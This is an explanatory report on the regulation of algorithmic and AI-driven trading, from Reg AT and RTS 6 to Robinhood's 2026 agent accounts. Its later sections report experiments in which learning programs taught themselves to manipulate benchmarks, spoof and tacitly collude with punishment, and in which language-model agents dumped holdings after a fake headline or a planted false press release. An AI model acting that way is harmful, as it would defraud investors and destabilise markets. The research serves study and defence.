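The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) recounts the history of the proposal, which the agency began work on after the flash crash and Knight's accident and published on 17 December 2015. The first version would have required pre-trade controls at the trading firm, its futures broker and the exchange, whereas the SEC's Market Access Rule puts this duty on the broker. The proposal also set standards for developing, testing and monitoring automated systems.

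The proposal would also have extended the CFTC's registration requirement to firms that used algorithms to trade futures through direct electronic access, even if they held no customers' money. Firms under the rule would have had to keep a repository of their source code that CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena, according to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal; Proposes Principles-Based Electronic Trading Risk Framework*.

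A subpoena is a formal legal demand that an agency normally uses once it is investigating somebody. Without the subpoena requirement, staff could have read code during routine supervision, before anything went wrong. They could also have read a firm's most valuable trade secrets without having to justify the request.

The CFTC received 54 comment letters on the first version. Many opposed the three layers of controls, the registration of new firms and the access to code. The CFTC held a public meeting in June 2016 and received 19 more letters, all expressing concern. The revised version of November 2016 cut the layers from three to two and changed the provisions on source code, but still allowed access to the code without a subpoena. Another 27 letters followed, with complaints that the rules were too prescriptive, might duplicate existing controls and would cost more than they were worth.

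On 25 June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), from the futures industry's trade body, FIA. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, objected to the assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading. He also thought a list of controls written in 2015 would soon be out of date. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the proposed access to source code a "likely unconstitutional" overreach, and argued that exchanges and trading firms already had good reasons of their own to control risk.

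Tarbert had a point about automation, because a person who mistypes an order can disrupt a market as badly as a faulty program. Quintenz's argument about self-interest is weaker. Knight had a strong incentive to avoid losing $460 million, yet it had no working limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected. The constitutional objection applied to only one part of the proposal, and the CFTC could have dropped that part while keeping the controls. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz, who voted against withdrawal, conceded that some elements may have been "a bridge too far" but thought others were worth keeping.

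The other dissenter, Rostin Behnam, cited the market for Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on interest rates, where messages reportedly increased tenfold in September and October 2019. The exchange responded by raising its penalties and cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam believed mandatory limits on messages could have prevented the episode. The episode gives some support to each side, since the exchange solved the problem without a new federal rule, but only after it had happened.

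The principles that replaced the proposal apply only to exchanges and give trading firms no new duties. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, put pre-trade controls on all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The rules and controls must be "reasonably designed". The CFTC believed that exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of these risks, and Behnam asked whether the exercise was "anything more than creating a box to check". The CFTC specifically rejected both the proposed registration requirement and the proposed access to code.

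### What European firms have to do

In the EU, Article 17 of MiFID II has applied since 3 January 2018. Azzutti (2026), in *AI Governance after MiFID II*, says lawmakers wrote it in response to the American flash crash. Firms that trade with algorithms must tell their national regulator. The regulator can then ask for details of their strategies, limits, controls and tests, but firms do not routinely hand over source code.

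The detailed requirements are in a technical standard called RTS 6. The EU issued it as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, partly to stop national governments from interpreting it differently. Britain kept it after leaving the EU.

RTS 6 covers both the testing of an algorithm and its use in live trading. Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market, check that it works with the exchange's systems, and set limits on what it may trade and where. A designated senior manager must approve its use. Once the algorithm is trading, automatic controls must block orders with extreme prices or sizes and disable a strategy that has traded a set number of times until a person has examined it. Traders and a separate risk team must both monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of possible trouble. The firm must also have a kill switch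 to cancel its unexecuted orders.

Each year the firm must assess its own compliance and test whether its systems could handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. It must also retest an algorithm after a substantial update. Regulators do not have the staff to examine every algorithm, so they rely on the firm's managers and compliance department. But a firm may overlook what it does not understand, as Knight did when it assessed its own controls.

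*Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* draws on interviews in 2021 with 19 people, mostly senior staff at trading firms but including three regulators. Firms had mostly tried hard to comply and broadly supported the aims of RTS 6. But one interviewee, who had worked on the compliance of algorithms for much of his career, admitted he could not read code. Another said his firm had hired consultants a month before the rules took effect to do the minimum. The kill switch was automatic at some firms and a chain of human decisions at others, and one manager said his firm did not have one.

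One firm had slowed some algorithms to escape the stricter requirements. This could be evasion, but if slower algorithms are less dangerous, the rule had a useful effect. Interviewees said little about the limits on prices and order sizes. The study suggests that firms may have set these so loosely that they rarely blocked anything, though it could not confirm this. The interviewees came from the researcher's own network, so their accounts are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often problems occur.

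A former FCA official quoted in the study said that regulators would return to the subject only after "some sort of flash crash", and one occurred about a year later.

### Citigroup's mistaken sale

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order-entry system had one field for the sale's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth more than $7,600. This created a basket of 349 orders, one for each company's shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the basket.

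| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| The order-entry system blocked part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended others after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries before the trader cancelled the orders. This was only 0.3 percent of the basket, but 24 times the intended sale. Within five minutes, an index of European shares was just over 4 percent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. This flash crash later prompted ESMA's review of pre-trade controls.

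The trader's choice of algorithm probably limited the damage as much as any of the controls did. The algorithm spreads a sale over the day, following the usual pattern of trading, and it ran for less than 14 minutes.

Citigroup's traders could override its "soft" blocks but not its "hard" ones. The hard blocks stopped any order for one company's shares that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares, but the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed. London had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and its $4 billion limit would have cancelled the whole sale. London did have a hard block on orders larger than 95 percent of a share's normal daily volume, which would also have stopped the basket, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the trading algorithms.

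The soft blocks produced a single window with 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. One warning concerned a $100 million limit on the basket, but because market data was missing, it stated that the total could not be found. Another missing price made the screen show the basket's value as minus 58 million, close to the number the trader expected. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that gave the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

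Once selling began, the trading system suspended orders for several reasons. One control stopped selling a share if its price had moved 15 percent since the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. This control suspended only eight orders.

Human monitoring did not stop the sale either. The team that normally watched orders from Citigroup's own traders was on leave. The desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders while it phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why the market had dropped. A second team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale. The trader had found the mistake on a screen showing the trading desk's overall risk.

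### Warnings before the sale

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) shows that supervisors had known for years that Citigroup's controls were weak. The PRA told the firm in 2019, 2020 and 2021 that its controls fell below expectations, and in 2020 it specifically mentioned insufficient pre-trade checks. In March 2021 Citigroup assessed itself against 11 concerns that the PRA had raised with the industry, found weaknesses in all 11 and listed 59 actions to fix them.

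In January 2021 Citigroup's staff asked for some redundant checks to be switched off, but a software bug caused a check for duplicate orders to be disabled too. That May, the firm accidentally generated more than a million orders for a single share. The monitoring staff didn't notice because the same fault had turned off the check that would have alerted them.

An outside reviewer, whom the PRA required Citigroup to appoint after the mistaken sale, found that the firm had tested its systems one at a time rather than following an order through all of them from entry to the market. Testing this way can miss a combination of faults even when many controls work as designed. At Citigroup, one system let $196 billion of the basket through after the trader overrode its warnings, and the next treated most of what it received as orders to carry out.

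The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), whose member Tom Ogg advised the PRA. Unlike Knight's penalty, the fines together exceeded the trading loss, so they probably gave other firms more reason to check their systems.

### What regulators have checked since

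The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and their self-assessments were generally better than those in a similar review in 2018. Firms usually introduced new algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that they examined closely. But some self-assessments left out whole parts of RTS 6, and some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the people who ran them. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on those companies to run the simulations.

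The review is encouraging, but it covered only ten firms, and none was a large bank with Citigroup's mix of desks and older systems. The FCA worked mainly from documents, data requests and meetings, and does not describe testing any firm's systems with mistaken orders. It asked two firms for attestations, or signed assurances, that they would make progress, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request. Knight's certificate is a reason not to rely on such assurances alone.

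RTS 6 requires firms to test each trading strategy but does not define "strategy", so a firm could describe everything it does as a single strategy or claim to have thousands. ESMA's February 2026 briefing defines a strategy by its objective and requires it to produce trading behaviour that a supervisor can observe. The briefing also lists changes after which a firm should consider testing again, such as entering a new market, replacing a data feed, retraining a machine-learning model or altering the threshold of a risk control, as Citigroup did when it raised one from 5 to 15 percent.

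### What reading the code would have shown

Access to source code would have helped most in the case of Navinder Sarao, whose "cancel if close" function was good evidence that he did not want his large orders to trade. But investigators would first have needed a reason to look at his program instead of everyone else's. The most likely reason was his pattern of cancelled orders, which they had missed.

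In the flash crash, the code or settings of the large fund's program would have shown that it ignored the price. A reader could have seen that this was risky but could not have predicted how bad the result would be, because that depended on what other traders did.

At Knight, the new version of the software would probably have looked sound, because the fault was in old code left on one server. A careful reader of the earlier version might have asked why it still contained an unused function. At Citigroup, the algorithm did what the firm expected, and the faults were in the limits, the warning window, the missing data and the staffing on a public holiday.

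These cases suggest that supervisors should inspect controls rather than read code. A supervisor with a table of every desk's hard blocks could have seen that London lacked a limit that New York had. Such a table would also reveal much less than source code about how a firm makes money, so a regulator that asked for it might meet less resistance than the CFTC did. Source code is more useful for establishing intent, and by the time an agency is investigating intent, it can usually justify a subpoena.

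### Whether it would help with programs that learn

Source code reveals less about a program that learns from data. Programmers write the learning method, but the program's behaviour also depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that it adjusts during training. Two firms could train the same code on different data and get programs that trade differently. To find out how one behaves, a supervisor would have to run it with the right weights and realistic market data. A repository would therefore be most useful if it kept each version in a form that investigators could run.

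Azzutti, a law lecturer at the University of Glasgow, argues that Europe's RTS 6 was designed for programs with fixed rules, which a firm can test before use and expect to stay the same. Article 17 lets regulators ask about a program's strategy, but even the developers of a learning program may be unable to describe it. The program may also change through many small updates, none large enough to require a new test. He also worries that such programs could learn to manipulate prices without anyone intending it.

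Suppose a firm retrains a model every night and tests it again only if its average order is more than 5 percent larger than the night before. If orders grow by 1 percent a night, after 30 nights they are 35 percent larger and the firm has run no new tests. If it compared each version with the last one it had tested, it would run a new test on the fifth night. ESMA warns firms about small changes that add up in this way, but does not set a method for measuring them.

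Azzutti, in *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, finds that the EU AI Act's rules for systems it classes as high-risk are more thorough than Article 17(2) of MiFID II on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, transparency and human oversight. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Article 17(2) is mainly about what firms tell regulators, and RTS 6 has more detailed rules on some of the same subjects. The gap is probably widest for training data, which matters little for a program whose rules a person wrote.

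In any case, these stricter rules do not apply to AI-based algorithmic trading, which is not a high-risk use under the Act, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II*, a law firm's summary of ESMA's briefing. ESMA instead expects firms to cover AI in their annual self-assessments and to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. Azzutti would extend the Act's approach to trading by ranking systems according to their methods, capabilities and how much depends on them. He accepts that regulators would need a legally unambiguous way to do this, which may be hard when a single firm combines several kinds of system.

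Azzutti also compares the dates of new trading technologies and new rules, and concludes that the lag between them is now at its widest, about a decade after the last major European reform. He calls this comparison somewhat simplistic, and it is only weak evidence that the rules no longer work. A limit on the value of a basket works equally well whether the order comes from a person, a fixed program or a learning one. Rules that depend on testing a program before use are more likely to become outdated, because a program that learns may have changed within a month of the test.

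### The four steps in America and Europe

The CFTC had evidence of the problem, since it had helped to explain the flash crash and knew about Knight. But its commissioners disagreed over whether the risk came from automation or from electronic trading in general, and therefore over whom to regulate. The rule change took more than ten years from the crash to the vote in June 2020, and ended with principles that most exchanges apparently already met. This makes the fourth step difficult, because a rule that changes little in practice has few effects to measure. The duty to report disruptions may help, since it should give the CFTC a record of when exchanges' controls failed.

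European lawmakers based their diagnosis largely on the American crash, and their rules took effect seven years and eight months after it. The first serious test in London came four years later, when the rules did not prevent a large mistaken sale. The FCA and PRA published a thorough explanation, but only two years after the sale, and ESMA's guidance came almost two years after that.

British supervisors detected Citigroup's weak controls before the accident, as the SEC had not done with Knight, but they were less successful at getting the bank to fix them. Citigroup was still working through its list of improvements when the trader typed 58 million into the wrong field. It added a hard block on basket value in London eleven days later.

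## Trading programs that learn: experiments on manipulation, collusion and herding

The programs at Knight and Citigroup followed fixed rules, and investigators could trace each accident to human mistakes. A program that learns from its own results may find a strategy that nobody at the firm thought of. Researchers have built simulated markets in which such programs manipulate prices or share profits like a cartel without being told to. This is a problem for American law, which generally defines manipulation by intent.

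Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. A program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, such as the profit it made, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates what each action will earn, so the program can handle new situations. The programmer chooses the reward but not the strategy. Some trading firms already work with this method. Hudson River Trading, for example, has described using a simulator built from historical market data to train a program to time its purchases.

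### Moving a benchmark at a loss

Many contracts take their price from a benchmark, a figure calculated from trades in the market. Suppose a company has agreed to sell a million shares at the day's average price, weighted by the size of each trade. If it can push that average up by 10 cents, it earns an extra $100,000. Even if it loses $40,000 by buying shares at inflated prices to raise the average, it still gains $60,000 overall.

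Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, describes how he and his colleagues gave trading programs this opportunity in a simulated market that matched orders much as a stock exchange does. They rewarded the programs only for profit and trained them separately with two deep reinforcement learning methods, one that chose from a fixed list of actions and one that chose from a continuous range. With both methods, the programs learned to trade heavily at a loss because they earned more on the contract than they lost on the trades. A person who did this intentionally would probably have broken the law.

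Both methods led to the same behaviour, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. But the researchers had given the programs a contract that made manipulation profitable, and the other traders followed very simple strategies (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*). Real traders might notice the pattern and trade against it. The experiment shows that a program can learn to manipulate a benchmark, but it doesn't show how often programs would do so.

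It also shows why such manipulation might be hard to detect. The other traders in the simulated market gained from the program's losing trades, so they had no reason to complain. The losers were outsiders whose contracts depended on the benchmark. The Consolidated Audit Trail would not include such private contracts, so an investigator using it would see the losing trades but not the reason for them.

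### Learning to spoof

A program may also learn to spoof, which Navinder Sarao did deliberately. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas analyse a market maker that offers to buy and sell a share and is penalised for holding too much of it. Its program had no separate action for spoofing and could only place ordinary orders, but some sequences of these orders amount to spoofing, such as a large sell order followed by an order to buy.

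Spoofing can work because traders respond to the balance of orders. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, traders placed orders for the immediate sale of Apple shares about 0.61 times a second when sell orders dominated the best prices, and 0.06 times a second when buy orders did. A program that makes the market look full of sellers may therefore attract real sellers and find it easier to buy. For every share that Cartea and colleagues considered, there was a range of penalties for which the most profitable strategy included spoofing. The program spoofed more when the penalty for holding shares was lower. A firm could therefore encourage spoofing by lowering that penalty, which looks like an ordinary risk setting.

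The result depends on whether other traders would react to a false order as they do to a real one. Bad news can produce both more sell orders than buy orders and a rush to sell, so the Apple figures may overstate how many sellers a false order would attract. Cartea and colleagues also tested a version in which a large order only sometimes shifts the balance of buy and sell orders, and found that spoofing could still be profitable if the shift was likely enough.

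### Sharing profits without an agreement

Collusion is harder to learn than manipulation, because each trader can gain by breaking the arrangement. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $1.20 more than its price, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by a cent. The more they buy, the less they earn on each share. The standard formulas for this kind of market, ignoring everyone else's orders, give these results:

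| What the traders do | Shares bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40,000 each | 80 cents | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back, like a cartel | 30,000 each | 60 cents | $18,000 each |
| One holds back and the other does not | 30,000 and 45,000 | 75 cents | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two learning programs in a richer version of this market, with random trades by others and a dealer who adjusted prices. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of scores for each action in each situation. They could not communicate, and they remembered only the previous period's price and the asset's value. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and measured collusion as:

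(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. When there was little random trading, the average score was about 0.75, and profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. In the example above, a score of 0.75 would mean a profit of $17,500 each.

To find out what sustained the profits, the researchers disturbed the price. The programs did not react to small disturbances, but they responded to larger ones by trading aggressively for about two periods, which reduced both programs' profits. This resembles a cartel punishing a member that breaks the agreement. When the researchers hid past prices from the programs, the collusion score fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the programs held back from aggressive trading because of how they responded to past prices.

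When there was a lot of random trading, the programs still earned more than competitive profits, but without punishing each other. Dou and colleagues call the cause "artificial stupidity". If a program trades aggressively and has bad luck, it may give that action a low score and never try it again, so it never learns that the score was too low. If it has good luck, it repeats the action, and later results gradually correct the score. Both programs therefore become too cautious, which happens to keep their joint profits high.

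In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which these programs never made. The objection to the word is fair, especially where the programs were merely too cautious. It matters less to other investors, because in both cases the market becomes harder to trade in and prices contain less information.

More advanced programs can also learn to punish rivals. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten pairs of deep reinforcement learning programs to sell the same asset over ten periods, a task like splitting up a pension fund's order. All ten pairs had lower costs than the competitive benchmark. The researchers then forced one program to begin with a larger, selfish sale. The other program responded by selling faster, and in every pair the first program lost more than it had gained.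 The second program had more profitable options that would have hurt its rival less, which suggests that its response was punishment rather than ordinary self-defence. However, the market had almost no random price movement, so a program could infer what its rival had done more easily than in a real market, where prices move for many other reasons.

### Many agents and one false headline

Programs can also do harm together without gaining from it. Herding occurs when many market participants make the same trade at once because they react the same way to a signal. Markets can absorb many errors if they are independent, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents running the same model may make the same errors.

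There is some evidence that they do. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If each pair's errors have the same correlation *r*, a standard formula gives:

equivalent independent forecasters = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For ten forecasters to be worth only 1.4 independent ones, *r* has to be about 0.68. At that correlation, a thousand forecasters would be worth only about 1.5. Better models may not solve this, because another study that Wang and Saxena cite found that more capable models acted more alike when trading.

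In Wang and Saxena's own experiment, three current language models each managed a holding of shares. All three sold everything after reading one fake headline, and again after reading the false press release that cut the value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. The researchers then put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. In a separate test without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent.

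The limit up-limit down pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline, possibly because the agents' sales arrived almost at the same time and the pause normally follows a 15-second wait. Two controls prevented the harm in both tests. One froze orders automatically without waiting for the language model, and the other capped losses at a limit the model could not override.

Published designs for trading agents generally lack these controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 of them and found none with a way to halt trading without consulting the model. No design both verified where a news item came from and checked it against other sources. Seven designs had public code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. One widely used design took more than 240 seconds to make a decision, which is too slow to react to a crash that lasts a few minutes.

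These are research designs, and none of the released code can send orders to a market. A firm that used one would have to build that part and could add limits there. The simulation measures the effects of agents behaving alike, but much of that similarity is built in, because its agents copy the decisions of three models. Real customers may give their agents different instructions, holdings and news sources. Still, the experiment is good evidence that limits outside the model are worth having, since they work even if the agents behave alike.

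Central banks have begun to study herding. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare portfolio managers built on language models with managers that follow simple rules. It aims to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike, and plans to explore ways of changing their behaviour. BIS has not announced any findings yet, but the project could give regulators evidence before a crash. It will be most useful if it varies the mix of models, because Gong argues that the risk to markets depends less on how intelligent agents are than on how varied and closely connected they are.

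### From simulated markets to real ones

The collusion experiments are further from real trading than the manipulation experiments. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and their programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one period a second during normal trading hours, even 20 million periods would take more than three years. Koulouris and Campajola's programs took only 400,000 periods, but their task was simpler.

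Firms can avoid the wait by training programs in a simulator. But a program that trains on historical data never interacts with its rivals' programs, so it has little chance to learn how they would punish it. In the spoofing study, two market makers that finished training before trading together sometimes coordinated and sometimes interfered with each other, but they coordinated when they learned while trading together. Collusion therefore seems most likely where a few programs keep learning in the live market.

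Most collusion research also uses two firms with the same algorithm, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), although economic theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows. Dou and colleagues give two reasons why traders might use similar algorithms. The more plausible one is that firms may build their programs on the same underlying models. They also expect traders to stick to basic algorithms, because a better one would set off a race that destroyed everyone's profits. This is not very convincing, because the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up.

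According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, there is substantial evidence that pricing algorithms have raised prices in real markets outside finance. In securities markets, there does not seem to be a publicly confirmed case of a program that learned to manipulate or collude by itself. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler said as SEC chair that high-frequency trading machines were already cooperating without human input, but a regulator's remark is much weaker evidence than a documented case.

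The lack of confirmed cases is only slightly reassuring. Regulators missed even Sarao's spoofing for years. Order records also do not show whether a person designed a strategy or a program learned it, so an agency could find learned spoofing without realising that it was learned. Meanwhile, the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

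Rauterberg explains that to prove manipulation in the United States, a regulator generally has to show a manipulative act and scienter, which in this area means intent. Sarao's "cancel if close" function was evidence of his intent. If a program had learned to place the same orders, investigators might find only an instruction to maximise profit.

*Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024) distinguishes programs that learn to manipulate on their own from those that people deliberately misuse. Investigators can still look for a person's intent in cases of deliberate misuse, but if a program learned to manipulate on its own, they need the kind of substitute for scienter that Hall asked about.

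Courts or lawmakers could hold a firm liable for recklessness if it ignored an obvious risk that its program would manipulate the market. This would change the law relatively little, and it would cover a firm that saw its program spoof in a test and used it anyway. But the standard might encourage firms to avoid testing, since a firm that never ran the test would have less evidence of the risk. The published experiments make ignorance a weaker excuse, because a developer who gives a program a large benchmark contract and rewards it only for profit should by now know that it may learn to manipulate the market.

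Placing a duty on whoever deploys a trading program would remove their incentive to avoid checking what it does. In December 2023 Senator Mark Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which did not become law. It would have made people who deploy AI liable for its violations of securities law, whatever they intended, unless they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent them. Rauterberg considers this close to a negligence standard.

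The main objection is that nobody has settled which steps are reasonable. Firms might produce paperwork instead of better programs, as Knight did with its certificate. The spoofing study suggests a more concrete duty, which is to use market data to work out which risk settings make spoofing profitable and then avoid them. A trading firm could probably do this, but an ordinary customer using somebody else's agent could not, so lawmakers would also have to decide when the duty should fall on the developer or broker instead.

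Azzutti would define manipulation by the harm it does and punish it with both administrative and criminal penalties. Rauterberg also wants rules that depend less on intent, with milder sanctions and more emphasis on prevention. But legitimate trading can do harm too. The fund that sold 75,000 futures contracts in 2010 was hedging, and market makers routinely cancel orders as prices change. If a rule punished every trade that moved the price sharply, investors might hedge less and dealers might withdraw when they were most needed. Milder penalties would reduce this problem but not remove it. A narrower rule could cover specific patterns, such as a firm repeatedly making losing trades that move a benchmark it profits from.

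Of these proposals, a duty on deployers has the best record, because the SEC enforced a similar duty against Knight without proving scienter. Regulators could combine it with rules against specific patterns and reserve the harshest penalties for people who meant to manipulate.

None of this would do much about collusion. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and the programs in these experiments never made one. Regulators also cannot hide past prices, the remedy that worked in the simulation, because investors need to see them. They could instead test for collusion by running rival firms' programs together in a simulated market, with and without past prices, and comparing the profits. No firm could run this test alone, because it would need its competitors' programs.

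## General-purpose agents enter retail brokerage accounts, 2026

On 27 May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to accounts holding real money. A customer writes an instruction in plain language, and a general-purpose agent built by another company decides what to buy. The customer doesn't need a trading firm, a simulator or training data.

### What Robinhood launched

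The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI agent operate other software. The customer adds a Robinhood link to a product such as Claude or ChatGPT, which gives the agent a set of tools. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten of them, which let the agent look up prices, check whether a share is tradable, simulate an order to see any warnings, and place or cancel a real one.

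On Robinhood, an agent can trade only in a separate account, using money the customer has deposited there. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the account numbers, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. In the first version, agents could buy shares and sell the ones they held, but could not sell short. Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap.

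Robinhood (2026) promised at launch that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", but a customer could tell an agent to trade without asking. The main limit on trading was the amount of money in the account. Robinhood's credit card for agents, launched the same day, had firmer controls. Cardholders had to set a spending limit and could choose to approve every purchase.

Robinhood said in its disclaimers that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers assume all risk for their orders. It warned that agents may misread instructions, act on outdated information and be hard to stop in real time. It also promised that if a trade looked wrong, its support staff could compare what the customer had asked for with what the agent did. That promise is consistent with the disclaimer if staff look only after a complaint. But the customer types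 the instruction into another company's product, and Robinhood did not explain in its launch statement how its staff would obtain it.

### From early adopters to every customer

Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood product executive, told Fortune (2026) in May that the company was aiming at technically skilled early adopters and wanted to learn from them. Robinhood had added options (contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price) by July, according to the technology news site The Information, and it added crypto after that.

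The larger change came in late September, when Robinhood made agents available inside its own app to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user named an agent, picked an OpenAI or Anthropic model and typed instructions such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Robinhood also showed "loops", which would let an agent trade on a schedule or all night, but its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed them as coming soon at the end of October. Agents inside the app ask for approval of each trade unless the customer turns this off. For outside agents, the approval feature was not yet available to everyone in November, according to the comparison site Finder.

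Finder puts the total at about 200,000 agentic accounts and just over $1.6 billion of trading, or about $8,000 of trading per account. Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day in late September, but few of these transactions can have been trades, because 30 million trades would average only $53 each even if agents had done all $1.6 billion of their trading in a single day. Most were probably requests for prices and other data. Hundreds of billions of dollars of shares change hands in America every day, so agents at Robinhood do not yet trade enough to disturb the market as a whole, though they could still move the share price of a small company.

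Other brokers have similar products. Webull lets all its American customers connect an agent, and its agents can also trade futures, which Robinhood's cannot. SoFi offers a more cautious tool that carries out strategies the customer has already reviewed. Roberts lists eToro, Coinbase and Public as also accepting outside agents, although according to Finder, Public keeps its AI inside its own app.

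### One instruction and one false page

Suppose a customer deposits $10,000 and writes, "Keep this account in safe dividend stocks." The customer also tells the agent not to ask before each trade. The agent decides that "safe" means companies with steady businesses and reliable dividends. While searching the web, it finds what looks like a press release from a small water company announcing a higher dividend. The page is fake, and the company is about to suspend its dividend. The agent sells $4,000 of another holding and buys 400 of the water company's shares at the market price of $10. A week later the company announces the suspension, the shares fall 30 percent, and the customer has lost $1,200.

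Limits on order size and credit do not catch this mistake, because the customer had the money and $4,000 is an ordinary order. They would have helped if the agent had confused dollars with shares, much as Citigroup's trader confused a value with a number of units. It would then have ordered 4,000 shares for $40,000, and the broker should have rejected the order for lack of funds. The separate account also caps the damage, because an agent that only buys shares with cash cannot lose more than the customer put in, however badly it reasons.

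But each limit applies to one customer. If 10,000 customers had agents that read the same page and reacted alike, they would buy $40 million of shares in a small company, and every order would be within its limit. The price might jump fast enough to trigger a limit up-limit down pause, but probably not if the agents bought over several hours.

Checks for erroneous orders miss the mistake too, because the price and quantity were normal. Exchanges would have no reason to cancel the trade, since the customer paid the going price.

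The duty of best execution requires a broker to look for the most favourable price reasonably available. Robinhood could fully meet this duty while filling an agent's mistaken order for 400 shares in the wrong company. Agents might also make the duty harder to police, because wholesalers pay Robinhood for its customers' orders, and The Information suggests that some agents' orders could be more attractive to wholesalers if the agents' strategies are easy to predict. It is unclear whether customers would then get worse prices.

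Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule, is the existing protection most relevant to the agent's error. It requires a broker that recommends a trade to a retail customer to have reasonable grounds for believing that the trade is in the customer's best interest. A human broker who recommended the water company after reading one unchecked web page would probably violate the rule. However, the rule applies only if a broker has made a recommendation. Robinhood classes the agentic account as self-directed and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours". If that classification is correct, no broker recommended the shares, so the rule did not apply.

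Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, consider it unsettled whether an autonomous system that trades for a retail customer is giving investment advice and, if so, whether the legal adviser is the agent's developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. They think the SEC may answer these questions case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation. It is therefore unclear whether best-interest duties apply, and to whom. This gap matters more than the others because those duties could have covered the error.

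The broker's records and the Consolidated Audit Trail would show who bought 400 shares, when and at what price, but not the false page or why the agent relied on it. That information, if anyone kept it, would be in the AI company's logs or the customer's chat history. An investigator with only the trading records could easily conclude that the customer had picked a bad share.

Requiring the customer's approval might have stopped the trade, but a preview shows only the details of the order, and those were all correct. To catch the error, the customer would have to ask why the agent wanted this company and then check the source. Some customers would do that, but others use an agent to avoid that research. Approval can also fail when the window does show the problem, as when Citigroup's trader clicked "OK" on one that stated the true size of the sale.

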